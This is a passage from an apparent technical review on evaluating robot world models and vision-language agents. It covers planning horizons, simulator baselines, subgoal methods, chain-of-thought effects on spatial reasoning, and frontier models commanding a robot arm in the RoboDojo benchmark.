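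Starting from points in successful expert demonstrations, the test compared the expert's next five control steps with 100 random sequences. The model predicted the result of each sequence over five steps. Each sequence's score was the smallest distance between its predicted states and the image the expert reached *L* steps later. The expert percentile is the percentage of random sequences that score better than the expert's. It is 0 if the expert's sequence scores best and about 50 if the scores are useless. The plannable range is the largest tested *L* for which the average percentile is 10 or less.

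On four tasks with doors and drawers, the range was ten steps for DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2.1 and five for the other three encoders. The expert took 16 to 53 steps on the sixteen tasks in the main evaluation, and typically about 33. When the target was the final image, no encoder met the threshold. The ranges are rough because the researchers tested no distance between ten and twenty steps. They also depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 20, the range for DINOv2 would be twenty steps, and with a threshold of 5, VideoPrism would have no range.

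Enlarging the predictor from 3.75 million to 305 million parameters improved its predictions but left the range at ten steps. Training V-JEPA 2.1's predictor on its own output for five steps instead of one raised the range from five steps to ten, but training it for twenty did not raise it further. A longer rollout during planning did help. For a target twenty steps away, the expert percentile fell from 33 with a five-step rollout to 16 with ten steps and 0 with twenty. In the drawer-closing task, the percentile was 75 with the five-step rollout, so the expert's actions scored worse than most random ones, just as fetching the block does in the example.

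Even a percentile of 0 doesn't mean the model can pick the best plan, because random sequences are easy to beat. Late in a search, the planner has to choose between sequences that are nearly the same. When Alrasheed and colleagues used altered copies of the expert's actions as the alternatives, the percentile for a twenty-step rollout rose to 12, and to 25 when the alterations were smaller.

Recordings from a real robot show a similar decline with distance. On 2,958 episodes from the BridgeData V2 dataset, the predictors had ranges of zero to five recorded steps. V-JEPA 2-AC, tested without retraining, ranked the recorded actions well for targets one step ahead but was close to chance at ten. A step in these recordings lasts a fifth of a second and isn't equivalent to a Meta-World step, so the ranges can't be compared directly. This test also measures only ranking, because no robot carried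 out the chosen actions.

### Planning with a perfect simulator

Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned world model with the simulator itself. The planner tried each candidate sequence there, restored the original state, and scored the sequence by the true positions of the gripper and objects. It still looked only five steps ahead. Over sixteen tasks with twenty episodes each, its success rate was 92% when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. In 165 of the 320 episodes, the planner succeeded only with the nearer target, and it never succeeded only with the farther one.

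With V-JEPA 2.1 as the encoder, the learned model scored 76% and 40%. This suggests that better predictions could help with near targets but would barely help with distant ones. The comparison is imperfect because the learned model measured distance between latent states, while the simulator used true positions. With distant targets on eight of the tasks, the perfect simulator scored 4% and the learned model 17%, probably because the distance between true positions was a poorer guide.

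Anyone who tests a planner in simulation can run the same check. If the planner fails even with perfect predictions, a better world model alone will not fix it, and the tester should look at the score, the rollout horizon and the search. A larger search didn't help much here. On three tasks that the planner always failed with the learned model, searching ten times as many candidates still produced no success in 60 attempts.

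### Feedback, longer rollouts and subgoals

The ranking tests start from expert states, but a working agent has to continue from whatever state its earlier mistakes have left it in. Alrasheed and colleagues therefore let the planner control the arm for up to 100 steps. The table shows success rates with V-JEPA 2.1 on the sixteen tasks.

| Target | Rollout | New images | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
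| Final image | 5 steps | None after the first | 23% |
| Final image | 5 steps | Every step | 30% |
| Final image | 30 steps | None after the first | 36% |
| Final image | 30 steps, same computation as 5 | Every step | 47% |
| Final image | 30 steps, six times the computation | Every step | 52% |
| Expert subgoals 5 steps ahead | 5 steps | Every step | 76% |

Feedback added 16 points with the long rollout but only 7 with the short one, because fresh images correct the planner's estimate of where things are but don't stop it from scoring the wrong plan highest. The longer rollout helped even when the planner could evaluate only 17 candidates per round instead of 100.

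The subgoals helped most, but they came from an expert's successful run of the same episode, so the 76% measures how well the model can follow a known route. The learned dynamics still mattered. In a separate test, an untrained predictor with the same kind of subgoals succeeded in only 0.8% of attempts. The final image was also unusually helpful because it showed the same episode. With a final image from another run, where objects could be in different places, the success rate was 25% with the five-step rollout and 32% with the thirty-step rollout.

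### A second world model that sets subgoals

A practical agent has to find its own subgoals. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a second, high-level world model provides them. It predicts in longer jumps, and on the robot each jump is coded as four numbers that summarise a chunk of ordinary actions. A high-level planner searches for a few jumps that lead to the goal. The latent state predicted after the first jump becomes the target for a low-level planner, which works out the ordinary actions. In the block example, one jump could take the gripper to the block and a second could carry both to 20, so the high-level search would not have to consider every 2 cm step.

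On a real robot arm given a single goal picture, this method succeeded in 70% of pick-and-place trials with a cup and 60% with a box. The ordinary V-JEPA 2-AC planner failed every trial. The low-level model had the same design and training data as that planner, so the improvement comes from the hierarchy. For each object, the researchers tested ten arrangements five times each. Repeats usually had the same outcome, so the 50 trials provide little more evidence about new arrangements than ten would. The difference between the two methods is still too large to be chance.

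The method requires a second model, and both models trained on about 130 hours of robot recordings. Most of its failures involved depth errors or near misses, which suggests that the high-level subgoals lose some detail that a precise grasp needs. However, on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the method succeeded more often with as little as a third of the planning computation per step.

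Scores on Push-T also depend strongly on the distance to the goal. DINO-WM succeeded in 84% of attempts when the goal was 25 steps away, 55% at 50 steps and 17% at 75. Adding the hierarchy raised these rates to 89%, 78% and 61%. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, report 98% on Push-T with a different model. A tester would have to match the goal distances before ranking that model against the others.

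### Imagined subgoals

PILOT gets its subgoals from a video-generation model, so it doesn't need a goal picture. The model generates a video of the task from the current image and a written instruction, and the planner uses six evenly spaced frames as targets. A VLA suggests an action sequence, and the cross-entropy method starts its search from that sequence instead of from zero. For an instruction such as "put the second block from the left behind the cup", the video model would have to choose the block, so a tester could check the generated frames to see whether it chose the right block.

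Liu and colleagues tested PILOT on four real pick-and-place tasks, with 20 attempts at each. It succeeded in 68.8% of attempts, compared with 55.0% without the VLA's suggestions and 13.8% for the VLA alone. Planning directly towards a photograph of the finished task, without subgoals, never worked, so the subgoals account for most of the improvement. The VLA's suggestions added 11 successes in 80 attempts, 8 of them on a single task, picking up a pencil case. On one task, the suggestions also cut the planning time PILOT needed to reach its best success rate from 32 seconds to about 10.

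The video model and the VLA, both already pretrained, needed ten demonstrations of each task. The world model needed the same demonstrations plus about five hours of unstructured robot movement. PILOT follows a fixed schedule of two planned actions per subgoal, so it moves on to the next subgoal picture even if the gripper has missed the object. All the generated videos for the real tasks showed the task being completed, but almost a third of the attempts failed, so a tester who looked only at the videos would have overestimated the agent.

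Subgoal quality made a large difference in simulation. On LIBERO-10, another name for the ten LIBERO-Long tasks, PILOT succeeded in 60% of attempts with imagined subgoals and 88% with frames from an expert's run. Part of the problem may be that the imagined subgoals are evenly spaced. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dream What I Can*, argue that a subgoal should be both useful and reachable. A frame just ahead is easy to reach but achieves little, and one far ahead may be out of reach. They train a video model on frames that balance the two, and a small policy follows the frames the model generates. Their system scored 91.2% on LIBERO-Long, but it doesn't search with a world model, so the result is evidence for better subgoals and not for MPC in particular.

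### Measuring distance by what the robot can reach

Another way to avoid the trap is to change the score. In the block example, the planner could count the steps still needed to finish. That count is 15 at the start, 10 after five steps towards the block, and 20 after five steps straight towards 20 cm. With this score, a five-step planner would fetch the block without any subgoal. *VJEPA* (2026) describes research that shapes the latent space so that distances approximate a value of this kind, and TD-MPC2 adds a learned estimate of future reward to its short rollouts. But such a score can be hard to learn. Alrasheed and colleagues trained scoring networks on demonstrations, and these did no better than plain distance.

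Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Vector-Quantized World Model*, build the idea into a planner called VQ-WM. They first train a controller to reach nearby target states. They then measure the distance between two states by estimating how many controller calls it takes to get from one to the other. From the recorded states, they select a limited set that the controller can reach reliably, and a second model learns which of these states can follow which. To plan, VQ-WM searches this network of states for the route with the fewest transitions, and the controller follows it using new images.

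Researchers tested VQ-WM on a real Tower of Hanoi with four disks, which takes at least 15 moves. All the agents learned from recordings of robot play, and the recordings for π0.5, a VLA, and Cosmos Policy, a world action model, covered no more than five moves at a time. Over 18 attempts, VQ-WM made 100% of the required progress, π0.5 made 3%, and Cosmos Policy made 5%. V-JEPA 2-AC made no progress even on single moves, but in one test it reached 94% on them when the researchers gave it six hand-picked pictures per move. With the same kind of help on the full puzzle, it made 27% of the required progress after training on play.

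This is strong evidence that VQ-WM can join short pieces of experience into a long plan, but weaker evidence of flexibility. The recordings came from this same puzzle, where a program chose legal moves and scripted motions carried them out. Four disks on three pegs have only 81 possible arrangements, so random play can cover much of the puzzle. VQ-WM also rejects transitions it hasn't seen, which prevents impossible plans but rules out new kinds of move.

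In a simulated version of the puzzle, VQ-WM's peak success rate was about 90% when it measured distance in controller calls and 40% when it used ordinary distance between latent states. It also did well on other simulated tasks. In one with a cube, buttons, a drawer and a window, it succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 47% for the best competing planner.

### Choosing among a VLA's suggestions

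A world model can also choose among actions proposed by an existing policy. Alrasheed and colleagues used a fine-tuned VLA, π0, to generate eight action sequences at each step, and the world model chose the one whose predicted result was closest to the target. The success rate across the sixteen tasks rose from 65% to 77% and did not fall on any task. Choosing with an untrained world model gave worse results than using the VLA alone. On seven tasks where the VLA had room to improve, choosing with the trained world model produced 82% of the gain from choosing with a perfect simulator.

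The world model can only select from the actions the VLA suggests. Adding it raised success from 25% to 49% on variants of familiar tasks, but only from 2.5% to 6.2% on tasks with new objects or motions. The world model also used expert subgoals, which the VLA alone did not have. With the same kind of subgoals and no VLA, the planner scored 76% on the sixteen tasks and 99% on the variants. There is little sign that the combination succeeds more often than the planner alone, but it has the advantage of comparing 8 candidates per step instead of 300.

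The VLA received the object's position from the simulator, so these aren't results for a purely vision-based agent either. A fair test of whether the method helps such an agent would remove that input and generate the subgoals without an expert.

### Why better-looking predictions may not help

Researchers often judge video-prediction models by how realistic their output looks. Tian and colleagues built a benchmark called VP² to test whether more realistic output also makes the models better for control. It has 11 kinds of simulated task, such as pushing a block or opening a drawer, and 310 scenes. The planner, goals and training data stay the same, and only the prediction model changes.

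They trained a model called FitVid in three ways. One version minimised pixel errors, and the other two also minimised a measure of visual difference, with a small or a large weight. The table gives each version's Fréchet video distance, a standard measure of how far generated videos are from real ones (lower is better), followed by its success rate.

| Task | Pixel errors only | Small visual weight | Large visual weight |
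|---|---|---|---|
| Push objects on a table | 30.7, 65% | 18.0, 67% | 24.3, 35% |
| Push the red button | 9.0, 58% | 5.9, 82% | 6.8, 32% |
| Push an upright block off the table | 20.5, 50% | 9.8, 75% | 7.3, 83% |
| Open a slide | 15.1, 38% | 10.2, 36% | 9.8, 13% |

In the upright-block task, the versions of FitVid with better-looking videos were also better at control, but in the slide task, the version with the best-looking videos was the worst at control. Another model, SVG′, had much poorer video quality on the upright-block task, with a distance of 51.7, but succeeded 80% of the time, more often than any version of FitVid.

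A planner needs predictions that rank its candidate actions correctly. It can choose a good action using a blurry model that shows the block moving when the gripper touches it and staying put when the gripper misses. If a sharp model shows the block moving either way, both actions get the same score. Tian and colleagues found this kind of error in a crisp prediction of a slide that opened by itself. Realism scores can miss such errors because they measure the whole picture and are usually computed on actions similar to those in the recordings. A planner also tries unfamiliar actions, and it will choose a bad one if the model wrongly predicts a good result.

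One possible remedy is to run several models and penalise actions on which they disagree. With four models, this helped slightly on one of three tasks, made little difference on another and slightly worsened results on the third, while using four times the compute. Making the models larger didn't reliably improve control either.

VP² also includes a run with the simulator in place of the prediction model. The best learned models did nearly as well as the simulator at pushing the blue button but much worse on the other tasks, where better prediction could still help. The target also matters. In Meta-World, even perfect prediction brought almost no benefit when the target lay far beyond the rollout.

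Realism and control sometimes improve together. *Co-Evolving Latent Action World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training a video model on five VP² tasks. The version with more realistic videos averaged a success rate of 21.2%, compared with 7.7% for the other. But even a control score can be misleading. *iVideoGPT* (2024) attributes part of its model's weak result on the slide task to a flaw in the benchmark's reward. Running the same planner with the simulator on that task would help a tester find out how much of the failure comes from the scoring.

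## Testing models that reason in words before acting

A VLM can also plan ahead by writing out a chain of thought (CoT) before it names a motion. A person can read this reasoning and look for the mistake, which is hard to do with a latent state. But CoT doesn't always make an agent more successful. It has made many models slightly worse at answering questions about photographs, though it can multiply the number of puzzles they solve when the puzzles are described in text.

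### How a wrong description spreads

A model that reasons before acting produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before. Sarch, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning*, write this as a product of probabilities. For written steps s₁ to sₙ followed by an answer or action a, it is

P(s₁ | I, q) × P(s₂ | I, q, s₁) × … × P(a | I, q, s₁, …, sₙ),

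where I is the image and q is the question or instruction.

The image appears in every term, so the model could look at it again at any step. But every term after the first also contains the model's own earlier text. For example, the model may make the earlier mistake of seeing two touching blocks as one. With five blocks at 10, 14, 20, 26 and 32 cm along the table, it writes "four blocks, at 12, 20, 26 and 32". It then picks the second entry in its list and sends the gripper to 20 cm, where the third block stands. Every step after the first is correct. Because the text is consistent, the model can find the error only by looking at the image again, not by rereading what it wrote.

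A longer description gives more chances for such errors. If a model places each block correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all five right in only 59% of scenes. A model that names the block directly still has to see the row, but it doesn't have to write out five positions first. Words also lose detail. "Just left of the cup" may be enough to choose a block, but it doesn't give the block's position precisely enough for the fingers to close around it.

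### Seventeen models on thirteen question sets

*Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, April 2026) tests how CoT affects seventeen VLMs on thirteen sets of multiple-choice spatial questions. Some sets cover position, size or number in a single photograph, and others involve depth, several views or motion. The researchers asked the models only for a solution in one prompt, and in the other also told them to write out their thinking first.

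The table shows average accuracy over the thirteen sets. The eight models below Qwen2.5-VL-7B started from it and then had extra training in reasoning.

| Model | With CoT | Without CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.7% | 62.7% |
| Vision-G1 | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| ThinkLite | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| GThinker | 62.5% | 39.4% |
| TreeVGR | 61.1% | 62.6% |
| VL-Rethinker | 61.0% | 62.2% |
| ViGoRL | 60.7% | 62.5% |
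| Vision-R1 | 58.9% | 59.6% |
| R1-Onevision | 46.9% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.8% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.9% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 60.6% | 61.9% |

Kancheti and colleagues report that chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 3% across a range of models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also lost 3% and did worse on eleven of the thirteen sets. Its largest loss, almost 8 points, was on a set about depth and distance, but CoT raised its score by nearly 2 points on another set of 3D questions.

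Six of the eight reasoning models did better without chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning, but only by 0.1 to 1.8 points. GThinker fell to 39.4% without CoT because it often produced blank lines until it reached its output limit, so that score doesn't measure how well it sees. More worryingly, seven of the eight models, when reasoning as they had learned to, scored below the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B answering directly.

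The five GPT models hardly changed. Only GPT-4o belongs to the seventeen, and the other four come from a supplementary test. Kancheti and colleagues suspect that short reasoning protects these models. GPT-5-mini wrote about 350 characters per question, while an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, wrote about 3,600 and often repeated itself. Another possible reason is that the GPT-5 models can reason in text the user never sees, so leaving out the request for CoT may not have switched their reasoning off.

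The models in the study only answered questions and didn't have to move anything. Most of the open models are small ones from 2025, which newer models have since replaced. A tester therefore can't infer from a 3% loss on these questions how often a current agent would pick up the wrong block.

### Answering about a blank picture

Kancheti and colleagues also replaced every picture with a plain grey one of the same size. With the usual answer options, random guessing would score 38.8%. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 38.6% without CoT, but several reasoning models scored near or above 44%, so some answers must be guessable from the wording of the questions.

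The researchers then added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was now always correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.4% of the time without CoT and 43.4% with CoT. The eight reasoning models chose it between 5.6% and 47.7% of the time. When asked where a cave lay in relation to some trees, ViGoRL described a cave entrance at the bottom of the grey picture, gave coordinates for it, and answered that the cave was below the trees.

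The drop from 76.4% to 43.4% is the strongest result in the study, because the model and the questions stayed the same and the change was large. ViGoRL's 31% is harder to interpret because its own prompt includes an instruction to choose the most relevant option if the right answer is unclear, and the score may partly reflect that instruction.

A repeat of this test should also offer the extra option with the real pictures, because a model that always refused would score 100% on the blank ones. For a robot agent, a tester could send one grey frame partway through an attempt and count how often the agent holds still or asks for a new image instead of naming a target.

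### Puzzles where reasoning helps

*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result from Spatial-Gym, where the agent draws a line through a grid from a start to an end without crossing its own path. The line may also have to pass through certain dots, separate squares of different colours, or enclose a region of a given shape. Reaching the end is easy for a search program, but meeting all the rules is hard. In the main test, the agent receives a text description of the grid and can choose only legal moves at each step.

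The researchers ran two sizes of a text-only model, Qwen 3, on 500 puzzles with extended reasoning switched on and off.

| Model and format | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, whole path in one answer | 12.6% | 1.2% |
| 14B, one move at a time | 10.2% | 3.4% |
| 32B, whole path in one answer | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| 32B, one move at a time | 10.6% | 2.2% |

When moving one step at a time, the models solved three to five times as many puzzles with reasoning as without. Without reasoning, the larger model did no better than an agent that picked legal moves at random, which solved 2.4%. Even the best of eight models, GPT-OSS 120B, solved only 16.0%, compared with 98.0% for people.

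More writing didn't always help, either. GPT-OSS 120B solved 21.6% of puzzles when it gave the whole path at once, but only 16.0% when it reasoned again before each move. In a published five-move example, it worked out the grid's coordinate system again at every step. When Kaesberg and colleagues let it undo moves, it reached the end in 94% of puzzles instead of 85%, but its solve rate was 5.8 percentage points lower. Models tended to use the undo to shorten their paths, although harder puzzles need longer ones.

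Qwen3-VL-32B, the one VLM in the comparison, solved 10.2% of the puzzles from text and 2.8% from pictures, a relative drop of 73%. On the easiest puzzles, its success rate fell from about 35% to 12%. A set-up error may explain some of the drop. The instructions for the picture version number the moves 0 for up, 1 for right, 2 for down and 3 for left, but the published message format uses 0 for right, 1 for up, 2 for left and 3 for down. If the model received both, it could have chosen the correct direction and sent the wrong number. But it could also answer with a word instead of a number, so only a rerun with matching numbers would show how much the mismatch mattered.

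### Does writing replace looking?

One explanation for both sets of results is that written reasoning helps a model search through possible moves once it knows the layout, but does harm when the model writes what is usually true instead of checking the picture. A text grid already names every symbol, so the model only has to search. Many of the photograph questions require looking and little search, since a person can answer them at a glance. The blank-picture test directly supports the second half of the explanation, because caves do tend to be lower than trees and the model wrote as if it had seen a cave.

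But the two studies used different models, tasks and answer formats, and any of these could explain the contrast. A proper test would use the same puzzles in text and in pictures, each with and without reasoning. Kaesberg and colleagues used two related models and reported every combination except pictures without reasoning. Adding that one might reveal little on their puzzles, because the score on pictures with reasoning, 2.8%, is already close to random play and could not fall much further.

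A tester could do better with the block task, which is easy enough for most models to succeed at sometimes. The agent would get the five positions either as a list or as a picture, and would either answer directly or reason first. One instruction, such as "pick up the second block from the left", would need almost no search. Another would need several moves in the right order, because the neighbouring blocks leave no room for the gripper. If the explanation is right, reasoning should help most when the agent gets the list and the harder instruction, and help least, or do harm, when it gets the picture and the simpler instruction.

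The GPT models' accuracy barely changed when they reasoned in words, which counts against the idea that writing always makes a model use the image less. Whether reasoning lowers accuracy seems to depend on what a model has learned to write, which training could change.

### Changing one condition at a time in VisGym

Most robot tasks require both looking and search. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines them in 17 environments, including jigsaws, mazes, sliding blocks and a simulated arm that reaches for a target or picks up an object. The model receives an image and calls a function such as "move" or "swap" with numerical arguments, then receives a new image and a short text about whether the action worked. Gemini 3 Pro did best of the twelve models tested, with success rates of 46.6% on the easy settings and 26.0% on the hard ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra solved most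 instances of a different benchmark, SpaceAct, in autumn 2026, so VisGym's figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Its controlled comparisons are more useful. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models, changing one condition at a time.

Four puzzles were tested both with pictures and with text characters in their place. GPT-5 did better with text on most of them, often succeeding three to four times as frequently, which suggests that its main problem was reading the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one puzzle, got worse on another and barely changed on the other two. The open models did poorly either way. In the puzzle where the agent moves matchsticks to correct an equation, every model did better with the picture. The text version drew large digits out of small characters, so the models still had to recognise shapes, and the shapes were distorted.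 A text version removes the vision problem only if it names the objects and their positions.

The researchers also removed the text feedback on whether an action had worked. All four models then did worse on average in the four environments tested. They often couldn't tell from the images alone that they had hit a wall or tried to slide a block into an occupied space. A robot agent has the same problem after a missed grasp, when the only sign of failure may be a block that is still on the table.

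The models generally did best when they could see about four past turns of the attempt and worse when they could see all of them, though Gemini 2.5 Pro made good use of a longer history in a maze. Each past turn contains an image, an action and feedback, so the experiment can't show which of these made the results worse. The finding still gives testers a reason to report how many past turns the model can see.

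Some facts are missing from the first image, and a model cannot work them out by reasoning. In one matchstick task, the agent has to move and turn a stick without knowing how far a command of a given size will shift it. Wang and colleagues trained a small VLM on two kinds of demonstration. The model succeeded 32.9% of the time when the demonstrations showed three moves towards the target, and 70.0% of the time when they showed two small test moves followed by one final move. The second kind taught the model to measure the effect of its commands before relying on them.

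### Tying each step to a point in the image

If models write their reasoning without using the image, one remedy is to make them give the location of what they describe. Sarch and colleagues trained ViGoRL, the model that reported a cave in a grey picture, to attach image coordinates to every reasoning step. On the block task, it might write "the second block from the left (412, 630)".

To make training examples, a larger VLM explored many chains of reasoning, each with its own points. The researchers kept chains that reached the right answer, including some that first went wrong and then turned back. ViGoRL learned to imitate these chains, and reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers and properly formed coordinates. The reward did not depend on whether a point lay on the object it was supposed to mark.

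The table gives the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters on SAT-2, a set of spatial questions, after different kinds of training.

| Training | SAT-2 |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with ordinary CoT | 50.0% |
| Learning to answer directly | 58.3% |
| ViGoRL's method without coordinates | 58.7% |
| ViGoRL's full method | 62.9% |

The coordinates added about 4 points. Without them, the procedure did hardly better than training the model to answer directly. On BLINK, a set of questions unlike those in training, the coordinates added 3 points, but each score has a margin of error of 2.3 points. On RoboSpatial, reinforcement learning with ordinary CoT scored 69.7% and ViGoRL scored 67.1%, a difference well within the margin of error.

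People who checked ViGoRL's points judged 72.8% of them accurate, so a coordinate the model writes may not match the picture unless something checks it. Across Kancheti and colleagues' thirteen sets, the 7-billion-parameter ViGoRL scored 60.7%, below the model it started from.

One version of ViGoRL can get an enlarged crop around a point it chooses, which reveals small details that are blurred in the full image. On V*Bench, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs, this version scored 86.4%, compared with 78.0% for the original 7-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, coordinates without crops raised the score from 74.2% to 79.1%, and adding crops raised it to 81.2%, though this second gain is smaller than the margin of error.

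*RoboPIN* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) added the missing check. The model labels each object with a name, an identity number, an image number and a point. Later steps refer to the object by its identity number, so "block 2" should remain the same block even from another camera. The reward depends partly on whether the model keeps its identity numbers consistent and, where the training data marks the correct region, partly on how many points fall inside it.

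The researchers trained the same VLM to reason in four formats and tested it on two sets of spatial questions.

| Format of the reasoning | EmbSpatial | SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no extra training | 77.1% | 70.7% |
| Text only | 79.3% | 76.3% |
| Text with coordinates | 83.1% | 74.0% |
| Text with boxes and identities | 81.5% | 76.0% |
| Text with points and identities (RoboPIN) | 84.7% | 78.7% |

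RoboPIN's format scored best on both sets, and removing the reward for accurate points lowered the EmbSpatial score by 2.7 points. Coordinates without identities helped on one set but did worse than plain text on the other. The comparison doesn't include a version trained on the same questions to answer directly. In the ViGoRL experiment, direct answers accounted for most of the improvement, so the gap between 77.1% and 84.7% may overstate the value of reasoning.

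RoboPIN also outperformed two other models on a real robot arm. In 20 attempts per task, it placed a toy according to a spatial instruction 20 times, completed a task that required both cameras 14 times, and completed a longer sorting task 11 times. The better of the other two models succeeded 12, 1 and 5 times. RoboPIN chose only the target points, and a separate motion planner moved the arm. The other models differ from RoboPIN in size and training data as well as in how they reason, so the trials are good evidence for the complete system but can't show that identity tags caused the improvement.

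### Seeing the result before acting

A model can also check a plan against a picture of its outcome. Wang and colleagues tested how much a perfect picture would help by showing models the finished scene at the start of five VisGym tasks. Average success rose substantially, so part of the difficulty was working out what the result should look like. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with the picture on two of the tasks, often stopping while the pieces were visibly out of place. Shown pairs of starting and finished scenes from those two tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged them identical in 80% and 57% of cases, which limits how much it could gain from drawing the outcome itself.

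*Reflective Planning* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds generated images to a VLM's planning. A simulated robot has to fit interlocking pieces into a board, usually in a particular order. The VLM is given images of the current scene and the finished board, and proposes an action such as "pick up the purple brick". An image generator draws the expected result, and the VLM proposes the next action from that drawing. This repeats for a few steps. The VLM then reviews its plan alongside the last generated image, and either keeps its first action or changes it. In one attempt, it switched from the purple brick to the yellow one because picking up the purple one would achieve little. Scripts carry out the chosen action, so the test leaves out most of the difficulty of grasping.

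The table shows success rates on 100 new boards, averaged over five runs, after three rounds of training.

| Training included imagined outcomes | Picture during the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 77.8% |
| Yes | None | 82.2% |
| Yes | From the image generator | 82.4% |
| Yes | From the simulator | 85.4% |

Most of the gain came from training. Once the VLM had practised revising its plans, using generated pictures during the test raised its success rate by only 0.2 percentage points, or one extra success in 500 attempts. The pictures also increased the time per decision from 0.45 to 11.1 seconds. Perfect pictures from the simulator added 3.2 points, so a better image generator might help somewhat. Even the 0.2-point gain may be overstated, because Feng and colleagues included a few test examples in the generator's training data.

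An agent that imagines outcomes may perform better because of its extra training, not because of what it imagines during the test. A tester can easily separate these two effects by switching off the imagined picture in the trained agent.

### When the answer is a robot action

EmbodiedBench (2025) is an early benchmark for VLMs that choose robot actions themselves. Its manipulation tasks include picking and placing objects, stacking them, sorting shapes and wiping a table. The model receives three-dimensional coordinates as well as images, and produces seven numbers for each action. *Robot-R1* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) lists average success rates of 4.6% for GPT-4o-mini, 9.6% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 13.6% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are small models from an earlier generation, so GPT-6 Astra's later robot results are a better guide to what general-purpose models can do.

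Kim and colleagues used the benchmark to compare three ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on robot demonstrations. The first version learned to state the gripper's next important position directly. The second learned to write a fixed sequence of plan, action and movement first, in a format similar to embodied chain-of-thought, a 2024 method for robot policies. The third, Robot-R1, wrote its own reasoning and was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for choosing the correct position from four options.

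On EmbodiedBench, the original model succeeded in 8.9% of attempts and Robot-R1 in 11.7%. The other two versions never succeeded. Kim and colleagues describe the change as a 31% improvement, but the published percentages correspond to about 20 successes in 228 attempts before training and 26 after. A difference of six could easily be due to chance. The two zeros aren't evidence for or against CoT either, because both versions had learned a narrow format and may have been unable to produce the output this benchmark requires, with or without reasoning.

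The researchers also asked the models open questions about which way the gripper should move, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 3. The direct version averaged 0.06, the version with fixed reasoning 0.70 and Robot-R1 0.76. But two further training runs of Robot-R1 scored 0.64 and 0.54, bringing its average to 0.65. This average is slightly above the original model's 0.58 but below the score of the version with fixed reasoning, so the evidence that learned reasoning beats a fixed format is weak here. Kim and colleagues also found that Robot-R1's reasoning grew shorter and more focused during training, which is compatible with the suggestion that long, repetitive reasoning is what hurts performance.

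A higher success rate still wouldn't show that the robot acts on what the model writes. RoboPIN answered 29.2% of EmbSpatial questions wrong when its reasoning contained a misplaced point, compared with 13.2% when the points were correct. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that errors spread from the reasoning to the answer, but difficult pictures could also cause both kinds of mistake. About 71% of the answers with a misplaced point in their reasoning were still right, so the model can't have relied on that point every time.

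Editing the model's reasoning is a more direct test. The tester keeps the image and the instruction, changes "second block, at 14 cm" to "fourth block, at 26 cm", and lets the model continue. If the gripper goes to 26 cm, the action follows the text. If it still goes to 14 cm, the model has either used the image to notice the error or ignored the text. Repeating the edit with the image blanked out can distinguish the two. A model that relied on the image to notice the error should now follow the text or stop. One that still reaches for 14 cm may have memorised the movement.

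Another useful test is to replace the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length. If the success rate stays the same, the content of the reasoning isn't contributing to it, and the tester can check whether a version that acts immediately does just as well. On a real table, that version would also spend less time waiting, so the scene would have less time to change before the gripper arrives.

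## Testing frontier models that command a robot directly

In direct control, a model has to specify every movement itself, whereas a model that only has to name the right block can leave the grasp to a script. Until recently, models rarely succeeded at direct control. Zhang and colleagues recount that in July 2026, Anthropic found that frontier models fully completed between 0% and 5.5% of their attempts at a set of LIBERO tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and within weeks several groups had tested it on large robot benchmarks.

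### The RoboDojo test

RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms, ranging from stacking bowls to plugging in a charger. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on all of them in September 2026. On each turn, the model uses three camera images and the robot's own measurements to choose a target for the gripper. It sends the target as a tool call, a structured command that software carries out by moving the arm. The next observation shows any remaining error.

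A call can set as many as 14 numbers, seven for each arm: three for the gripper's position, three for its angles and one for its opening. Anything the model leaves out stays as it is, so lifting the gripper straight up takes only one number. The software converts the target into joint motion, but it doesn't choose a grasp or guarantee that the arm will avoid hitting other objects.

An attempt ends after 100 calls or when it reaches the simulator's own step limit. Long movements use more of those steps than small corrections do. The model gets no depth readings or object positions. Its only other tool lets it give up.

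GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 472 of 2,100 attempts, or 22.48%. (The result appears elsewhere as 23.1%, which doesn't match these counts.) On 10 September, the best of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard, DM0.5, had a success rate of 19.34%. Two other general-purpose models used the same tools as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of 2,100 attempts and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.92% of 420, so the tools alone can't explain GPT-6 Astra's result.

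The table shows success rates in RoboDojo's five categories. Open-ended tasks specify the goal in free language or with a picture.

| Category | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best trained policy in the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
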